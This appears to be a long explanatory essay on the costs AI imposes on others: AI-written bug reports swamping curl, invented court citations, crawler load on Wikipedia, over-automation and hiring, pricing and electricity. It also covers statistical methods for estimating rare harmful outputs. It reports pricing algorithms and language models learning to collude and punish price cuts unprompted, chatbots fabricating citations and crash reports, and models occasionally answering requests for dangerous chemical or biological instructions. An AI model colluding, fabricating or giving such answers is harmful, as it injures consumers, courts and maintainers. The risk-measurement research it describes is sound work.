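Suppose a security report takes three hours to write and one hour to check. If reporters spend 300 hours a month writing, they produce 100 reports, which take maintainers 100 hours to check. If AI cuts the writing time to three minutes per report, the same 300 hours produce 6,000 reports, which take 6,000 hours to check. The maintainers' share of the total work rises from a quarter to about 95%.

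Reporters might run out of things to report long before that, so it also matters which reports are worth writing. Suppose the project pays $1,000 for each real flaw and reporters value their time at $40 an hour. A report that takes three hours to write costs $120, so it's worth writing only if it has at least a 12% chance of being right. A report that takes three minutes costs $2, so it needs only a 0.2% chance. For reports that just break even, maintainers used to spend about 8 hours checking for each real flaw, and now they spend 500. Most reports will be better than that, but the maintainers can't tell which ones until they have checked.

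The effort of making a claim used to filter out some insincere ones, since few people would spend three hours on a claim they didn't believe. Employers have lost a similar signal from job applications.

### curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars and televisions among other things. He founded the project and still leads it. In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which rewards people who report real security flaws, and over nearly seven years it paid more than $100,000 for 87 of them. More than 15% of reports used to be real. In 2025, the share fell below 5%, so the maintainers had to check over 20 reports to find one real flaw, when about seven had once been enough.

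Some reports were entirely fictional. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one that described a crash in a nonexistent function and included made-up debugger output. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg first tried to deter such reporters. He asked them to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Those he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped but not enough.

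The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem. Money can't be the full explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and had no meaningful increase in reports. Reports to curl dropped substantially at first, but the project had moved to a different reporting platform at the same time, which could also have put people off.

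The reports then resumed, even without the reward. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, 15 to 16% were real, and the fictional ones had almost vanished. He credited better AI tools, and the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js supported his account, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

Accurate reports still burdened the maintainers. Each takes hours or days to assess, and Stenberg finds that better reports take longer, although the fix is usually quick. He quotes a Contrast Security estimate that an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security products, and the half hour is its assumption, but the review would cost far more than the scan even at two minutes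 per finding.

In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. At three hours each, that is about thirty hours of work a day. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he explains that the project can't simply discard reports written with AI, because every recent report involved AI to some extent and some describe real dangers to users.

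Many other reported bugs involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so the suggested fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove. curl had asked to join the service, so this burden was partly its own choice, and Stenberg says the project may reconsider if the findings stay this trivial.

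### What helped the maintainers

curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. The maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work they had neglected, as Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recounts. Paying customers kept their support during the pause, yet no company signed up to get it. The maintainers had feared an avalanche afterwards, but only seven reports came in the first week, one of them real, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 8 August 2026. The pause gave them a rest but no lasting reduction, since the flood of ten a day came less than three months later.

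Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Some of the burden therefore moves from the maintainers to curl's users. By 18 November, the maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all 45 of Anthropic's findings, but eleven of the bugs still needed fixing.

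HackerOne, the company that runs curl's reporting platform, stopped taking new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March 2026. *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, reports that about 80% of the programme's payouts had gone to people who found flaws and 20% to support for fixing them. That split made sense when finding flaws was harder than fixing them.

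AI can also help when the people using it filter some of its findings, or when the project has agreed to review them. In 2025, curl's maintainers reviewed 809 possible problems reported by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% of these, or roughly 120, were real and the maintainers fixed them, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 17 October 2025. They also had to reject nearly 700 false leads.

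### Invented cases in court

A chatbot can invent a court case with a plausible name and reference, and the only way to find out is to look the case up. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such inventions. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026).

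The database omits invented cases that nobody noticed, so the true number is higher. But part of the growth may reflect better detection, because judges now know what to look for and the database relies on people sending in examples.

When a court filing cites a case that an AI made up, the opposing lawyers are the first to lose time, because they have to search for the case before they can tell the judge it doesn't exist. In one Alabama case, the court ordered the attorney responsible to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Such an order shifts the expense to the person who caused it, but it doesn't pay for the court's own time. Other people with cases before the same judge may also wait longer. Nobody can say how much longer, because the federal courts don't collect standardised data on these cases,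 as Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* points out.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes a LawDistrict analysis that found about 60% of the US cases involve people representing themselves. Some of these people could not have afforded a lawyer and might have filed nothing without AI. A count of false citations leaves out any benefit they got from being able to make their case.

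Better models only partly reduce the problem of invented citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier models. Newer models also cited more cases per document. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 10 citations would contain 0.7 invented cases on average, while one with 20 would contain 1.3 and someone would have to check all 20.

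Courts have responded with fines, disclosure rules and outright bans on AI. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that this patchwork has done little to stop the false citations. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) supports that view. It counts 207 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, though the number might have risen faster without the penalties.

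Automatic checking looks more promising. Of 3,609 errors that LawDistrict reviewed, 53% were invented cases and 20% were false quotations. Software can catch most of these by searching a database of real decisions. But 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and someone usually has to read the case to catch those.

Courts can add to the problem when they use AI themselves. In October 2026, a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order had cited a nonexistent decision and statements by fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical. A law clerk had used an AI tool, according to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

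### Journals and research grants

Peer reviewers are mostly unpaid, so people who submit easily written papers use up reviewers' time without paying for it. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, counted papers that linked one factor from a large American health survey to one disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024. The timing fits the spread of language models, and the researchers suspected AI-assisted writing but could not establish how the papers were produced. The survey data are also free and easy to download, which makes them attractive to companies that sell ready-made papers.

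In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. A cap like this works even if reviewers can't recognise machine-written text, but it also restricts researchers who have more than six good proposals in a year.

### The load on Wikipedia

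AI also raises costs for the public websites from which models learn. Companies copy web pages using automated programs called crawlers, and the websites pay for the servers that handle the crawlers' requests. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to programs collecting material for AI models.

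Bots made up about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, where they cost little to deliver. People mostly read those pages, but crawlers also request obscure ones, which have to come from the main data centres at greater cost. Some of the bots don't belong to AI companies, so 65% is an upper limit on those companies' share of the expensive traffic.

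Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025) that Wikipedia's human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. The foundation noticed the drop only after it improved its detection of bots that pose as people. Miller blamed AI answers, search engines that answer questions directly, and young people's preference for social video. A comparison of one year with the next can't separate these causes.

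### Clicks and questions

Studies of individual searches measure the effect of AI summaries more directly. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, a Pew Research Center study, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

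Google disputed the study's method. The searches with summaries did differ from those without, because Google showed summaries mostly for longer queries and full questions. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have intended to visit a website. The summaries probably reduce clicks, but the gap between 15% and 8% may overstate the effect.

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, had been losing activity for years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Stack Overflow's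 activity fell by 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

This comparison would be misleading if something else, such as layoffs at American software companies, had affected only Stack Overflow at the same time. Evidence in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* makes that less likely. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline at Stack Overflow, concentrated in topics that ChatGPT handled well, but none in programming communities on Reddit. They suggest that people stay where they have social ties as well as answers.

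### Lost answers and lost revenue

A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a faster answer, but nobody else can read it. If she had asked on Stack Overflow, the answer would have stayed online for everyone who later had the same problem, and for the companies that train models. Their loss is an externality because no price she pays reflects it. The loss would be small if the missing questions were mostly repeats. However, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in how users rated the remaining posts, whereas one would expect ratings to rise if only the worst posts had disappeared.

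A publisher's lost revenue may be only a transfer to other companies, but the public also loses if the publisher stops producing useful pages and nobody else produces them. A fall in clicks doesn't show whether this has happened, because clicks measure visits rather than what publishers produce.

AI crawlers add to Wikimedia's server costs by using computing capacity that donors paid for. Those costs remain even if every reader prefers the AI answer.

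Payments from AI companies can correct part of this problem. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pay for a dedicated feed of its content, which can cover the cost of serving them. Stack Overflow signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. Neither arrangement pays the volunteers who write the content. Wikipedia also draws its new editors and most of its donors from its readers, so licence fees may keep its servers running without replacing the editors it loses.

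Wikipedia's editors have reduced the work of checking articles. In August 2025, the English edition began letting administrators delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs of unreviewed machine writing, such as references to books that don't exist. Small editions have fewer people to check articles. AI translation could help these editions most, since they have the fewest articles, but only if someone who speaks the language reads the result. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had filled it with faulty machine translations, and in 2025 he asked for it to be closed.

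## Costs that pass through jobs, prices and markets

Publishers lose income when readers switch to AI answers, as do translators when clients switch to software. These losses are pecuniary, meaning they come through the market. They indicate a market failure only if the market has another flaw, such as wages that don't adjust, workers who can't borrow or insure themselves, or sellers with power over prices.

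### Why firms might replace too many workers

In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) listed excessive automation among the possible costs of AI, along with damage to competition, privacy and political debate. He found no conclusive evidence that these costs were imminent or substantial, and he attributed them to how companies were using the technology. He warned that more competition might not be enough to contain them.

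Firms may automate too much because some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and her next best job would pay $20. A machine that does her work for $25 an hour saves her employer $5, but it uses up $25 of resources to free labour worth only $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that automation targets such jobs. They estimate that the resulting waste offset 60 to 90% of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016, before today's language models.

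Displaced workers also need time to find new jobs, and many can't borrow in the meantime. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) show that firms then automate too fast, because they ignore the income workers lose when they need it most. In their model, the best policy slows automation considerably and raises welfare by 4%.

### A model of lost demand

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) adds a mechanism that depends on competition. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces spending on its whole industry's products. The firm keeps all the wage savings, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

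Their basic model has N identical firms selling the same product. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks, all done by people at first, and chooses what share α to automate. Wages are fixed, output is the same whoever does the work, and owners spend none of their profits on the product. The steps are:

1. Automating a task replaces a wage w with a smaller AI cost c, which saves s = w − c.
2. The firm automates the easiest tasks first. Fitting AI to the next task costs an extra kα, which rises as the firm automates more.
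3. The displaced worker recovers a share η of her wage from a new job or benefits. She would have spent a share λ of the rest on the product, so the industry loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales.
4. All firms charge the same price and sell the same amount, so each loses ℓ/N.

A firm that considers only its own profit automates until kα = s − ℓ/N. If all the firms could agree on the rate that maximised their joint profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at kα = s − ℓ. The gap between the two rates is

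ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

The gap is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of competitors. Every firm in the model foresees the lost demand, but a firm that held back would mostly help its rivals.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms, an AI cost of 30% of the wage, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. If the wage is $100 and k = $100, automating a task saves a firm $70 and reduces the industry's sales by $35, but the firm loses only $5 of those sales. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although their combined profit would be highest if each automated 35%. The table shows the effects per task, averaged over all tasks and compared with no automation.

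| Change per task | 35% automated | 65% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' profit | +$6.13 | +$1.63 |
| Workers' income | −$24.50 | −$45.50 |
| What buyers pay for the same goods | −$12.25 | −$22.75 |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the excess a deadweight loss that harms owners and workers alike, but they count only profits and wages as welfare. Output is fixed in their basic model, so when demand falls, the price falls and buyers get the same goods for less. Going from 35% to 65% costs firms $4.50 and workers $21, but it saves buyers $10.50. The rivals' lost sales are therefore a pecuniary effect, like the canal's losses to the railway.

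A net loss of $15 remains because most of the labour that the firms stop using is wasted. This assumes that the 30% of income workers recover is pay for useful work and that their idle time has no value. The market failure depends on displaced workers staying idle or earning less. If they all found equally well-paid jobs, ℓ would be zero and the firms would automate the amount that is best for them jointly.

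The size of the gap also depends heavily on λ, and few people spend half their income on the products of their own industry. If λ were 1% and everything else stayed the same, the firms would automate only 0.6 percentage points too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is fair, but the problem then becomes a general shortage of demand, which governments and central banks have some means of correcting. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models the central bank's role. In its model, AI lowers the demand for labour in the short run, and unemployment can follow because wages don't easily fall.

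In the layoff model, wage adjustments would narrow the gap but not close it. Mass layoffs together with falling profits would best support the model, but nobody has yet observed that combination. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves say that if new jobs keep pace with automation, they will have identified a vulnerability rather than a crisis under way.

### Lost training

Junior lawyers learn the trade by reviewing contracts and looking up precedents. If software does that work, a law firm saves their salaries, but other firms lose some of the senior lawyers those juniors would have become. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn only through the tasks they do. In the model, firms automate too many junior tasks and invest too little in creating new ones, because each firm ignores its effect on how fast everyone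 learns.

Afrouzi and colleagues call this a pecuniary externality because it works through future wages, but it still makes the economy less efficient. A single worker could not change how many tasks firms leave to people by accepting lower pay. When learning matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, skilled managers use cheap AI to create new work that juniors learn from. In the other, automation removes the junior work and the supply of skilled managers shrinks. Cheaper AI makes the first state better and the second worse, so a general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging the new work as well as the automation.

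Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes a different market failure, in which novices can't borrow to pay for training. A novice would pay to work with the best expert in her field, but banks won't lend her the money because they can't seize her skills if she defaults. She can pay only by accepting a low wage, and the wage can't go below zero. If AI makes her labour less useful to that expert, she may have to learn from a worse one. Output rises at first, but later growth can slow even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. The opposite can also happen if AI saves experts so much time that they take on more juniors.

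Both are market failures if the models are accurate about real careers. There is little direct evidence, but Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI learned fewer skills.

### Are young workers already losing out?

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no sign of widespread job losses in these records. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

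Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

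The 19% is a gap in employment between occupations, not a count of lost jobs. Suppose two occupations would each employ 100 young people, but five end up in the second instead of the first. The first then has 95 and the second 105, a gap of almost 10%, although nobody is out of work. Across the whole payroll sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment in every older group grew.

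The fall in junior hiring may be due to remote work rather than AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) notes that the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones that people can do from home, and managers may be less willing to hire beginners whom they can't easily train in person. The paper uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When Lambert and Schindler look at each factor alone, a large increase in exposure to AI or to remote work predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

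The timing of the fall in junior hiring has been used as evidence both for and against AI as the cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release, so he suspects remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had only returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, and that they have since fallen below it. The gap was 15% in July 2025, has widened since, and persists when they control for remote work.

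These results are hard to reconcile partly because the two kinds of exposure overlap heavily. If researchers measure one more accurately than the other, they may attribute some of the other's effect to it in a statistical model. An occupation's exposure to AI is also only a rough guide to how much its employers use it. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for better data on actual adoption for this reason. The studies also measure different things, since the junior share of new hires can fall without any change in how many young people have jobs.

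Other results favour the sceptics. OPB reports that a New York Fed analysis found AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That suggests a wider cause, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI on graduates.

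Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap they report. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. AI may well explain part of it, but nobody has established how much. Even a proven effect on hiring would not be enough to show a market failure. Researchers would also need to know what the people who weren't hired did instead, and whether they found other work that taught them as much.

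### When every cover letter is good

Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a carefully tailored application, because it took effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and the price they want. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

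Before language models became common, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better than another raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models became common, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to involve less effort.

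To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and removed the written signal entirely. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost jobs to cheaper rivals when they could not show their ability. Reputation on the platform was a poor substitute, because workers' visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

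In a simulated market where writing reveals nothing, average wages fell by 5% and workers' total gain from the market fell by 4%. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages roughly made up for less able workers. These figures don't measure how many people have actually lost jobs this way.

The loss of the signal is a real externality because an applicant who uses AI makes every other applicant's letter less informative, and that harm doesn't depend on a change in prices. It resembles Greenwald and Stiglitz's case of employers who can't tell applicants apart. But the total loss in the simulation was only about 1%, partly because applicants save the time they used to spend on letters. Employers can use tests or paid trials instead, although these also take time.

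### Software that sets prices

Shops and online sellers increasingly use software to set prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which such algorithms learned to collude without being instructed to. An algorithm may try many prices and record the profit from each. If a rival always matches its price cuts with cuts of its own, the algorithm can learn that price cuts are unprofitable, and both sellers end up charging more than under competition.

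*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs in a simulated market could keep prices high without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price, the other retaliated, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The retaliation suggests collusion, because programs that were merely bad at competing might also charge too much but would have no reason to punish a price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models also reached high prices, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

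Higher prices cause a market failure as well as a transfer. Suppose two sellers offer an item that costs $6 to supply, and their software raises the price from $7 to $9. A customer who would pay up to $12 loses $2, which the seller gains. A customer who would pay only $8 goes without, and the $2 difference between the item's value to her and its supply cost is lost without anyone gaining it. Customers also have no part in the deal between the seller and its software supplier.

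Collusion is easier in laboratory markets than in many real ones. Laboratory markets usually have a few sellers and stable rules, and the simple programs can practise for a very large number of rounds. Real sellers face new competitors, sudden shortages and customers who compare prices elsewhere, and a manager can override the software. Language models need less practice than the simple programs because they arrive already trained, and they can reach high prices quickly. Markets with few sellers and prices that everyone can see, such as neighbouring petrol stations, are also more like the laboratory than markets with hundreds of sellers. The experiments show that collusion is possible without an agreement, but they can't measure how much shoppers now overpay. A trial in a single shop would miss collusion if the rival's software had no time to respond.

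### Who pays for the electricity

One way data centres can raise other people's electricity bills is through the wholesale price. In many wholesale markets, every buyer pays the price of the most expensive power station needed at that moment, so if a data centre makes a costlier station necessary, everyone's price rises. Households lose, but the owners of cheaper stations gain, and the higher price encourages companies to build more stations. This is a pecuniary effect, meaning one that works through prices, and it isn't a market failure unless something else is wrong, such as rules that prevent new stations from connecting or generators that hold back supply.

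Regulators often spread the cost of power lines over all customers. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay one cent per kilowatt-hour for the network. A data centre then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand.

| Extra network cost per year (invented) | Network charge per kilowatt-hour | Effect on existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the grid has spare capacity | 0.83 cents | They save $17 million |
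| $20 million | 1.00 cent | No change |
| $50 million | 1.25 cents | They pay $25 million more |

The data centre therefore raises other customers' network charges only if serving it costs more per kilowatt-hour than the old average. In the last row, it pays only half of the $50 million cost it causes. This is an externality in the strict sense, because the company has no reason to consider the other half when deciding where to build. Charging the company directly for the new lines would remove the externality. If the data centre closes before the lines are paid off, the existing customers' charge rises to 1.5 cents unless the company has signed a contract to cover the cost.

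Power stations that burn fuel add another real externality, because their smoke harms the people who breathe it whether or not anyone's electricity bill changes.

### Gains that no price records

Anyone who counts the translator's lost income should also count what clients gain when software lowers the price of a job from $100 to $60. A new client who would have paid at most $90, and so used to go without, now gains $30. The translator loses nothing on that job, because she would never have had it. Wage and employment figures don't include this new client. Sales figures also miss much of the benefit. For example, someone who would pay $20 a month for a chatbot but gets it free gains $20 a month, and there is no payment to record.

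Most of these gains go to the buyer, so they aren't external benefits, but they still count when deciding whether a product does more good than harm. Other gains reach people who have never used AI, for instance when cheaper translation lowers the price of a book. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that more productive AI would make each dollar buy more goods, and that their measure of welfare understates this gain. They don't claim that better AI leaves people worse off overall.

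In the layoff model, more competition makes each firm more willing to replace its workers. But competition also makes high prices harder to sustain, so more of the savings from automation reach consumers.

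## What changes when one model has a billion users

A billion users can run into rare failures that tests before release are far too small to reveal, and a fault in one popular model can hit many people at once. Some researchers also argue that many moderate harms could build on one another until they amount to a catastrophe. A product with a billion users does more total harm than the same product with a thousand, but it also does more good, and the harm per user may be no greater.

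### What 10,000 clean tests show

If each query independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A trial of 10,000 emails would therefore probably miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000 emails. The same formula applies to repeated prompt injection attempts.

Testers face the problem in reverse, because they know how many failures they saw and want to know p. If they saw none in n tests, they can ask how large p could be and still give a clean result 5% of the time:

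(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At a billion queries a day, that bound allows up to 300,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need to run three billion tests without a failure, which equals three days of the product's traffic.

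The rule also assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones. OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is closer to real use than a benchmark is, but even with no failures in that many tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 18,000.

Volume also affects how much prevention is worth. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million queries, costs somebody $100 each time, and would cost $1 million to fix. In a product with a million queries a day, the failure does about $3,650 of damage a year, so the fix isn't worth the money. With a billion queries a day, it does $3.65 million of damage a year, and the fix pays for itself in about 100 days. A level of safety that makes sense for a small product can therefore be too low for a large one. If outsiders bear the cost of the failures, though, the developer would pay for the fix and save nothing.

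### Forecasting the worst query

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. A query like that will almost always pass a single test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues instead estimate each query's probability of getting a bad answer. They use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to get one.

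The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. It has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p of the bad answer.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. In theory, the score that one query in n exceeds should rise steadily with ln n.
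4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

In the invented example below, the worst query among 100 gets a bad answer with probability 10^−6, and the worst among 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it will shrink by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the worst query | How obtained |
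|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Their forecasts for the worst query underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

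Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key word from the instructions. In that experiment, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a billion queries is a million times the size of a 1,000-query test. They think the trend would hold at that scale, but they couldn't check. They also assume that the mix of queries stays the same, and they did not study what happens when it changes. A forecast based on what people asked Grok in mid-December 2025 would have been little use two weeks later, when requests to undress women became a craze.

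### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that trying each request only once can miss many that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models trained to refuse such requests. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

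Sampling each query 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each appearance of that answer then counts as 0.0002 of a failure (0.0001 ÷ 0.5), which brings the average back to 1 in 10,000. They can calculate this weight because a language model assigns a probability to any text. For risks of about that size, 500 samples were enough, whereas the unaltered model would probably produce no harmful answer in 500 tries.

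Another model also reworded each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A test that uses one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the request in general. But estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well.

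That success comes from a narrow test. The two groups of rewordings came from the same source, so the test also left out changes in what people ask. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, not long conversations or agents. The method also requires the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which most developers of commercial models don't publish.

### Failures that arrive together

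The total number of failures doesn't show when they happen. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI system to process orders, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on any day. On average, 10 systems fail per day, whether or not the failures are connected.

To measure the variation around that average, count each firm as 1 if its system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The variance for one firm is p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of n such terms plus a covariance for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of firms. If every pair has correlation r, each covariance is r × p(1 − p), so

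variance = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)

The table gives the square root of this, the standard deviation, for n = 1,000 and p = 1%.

| Correlation r | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

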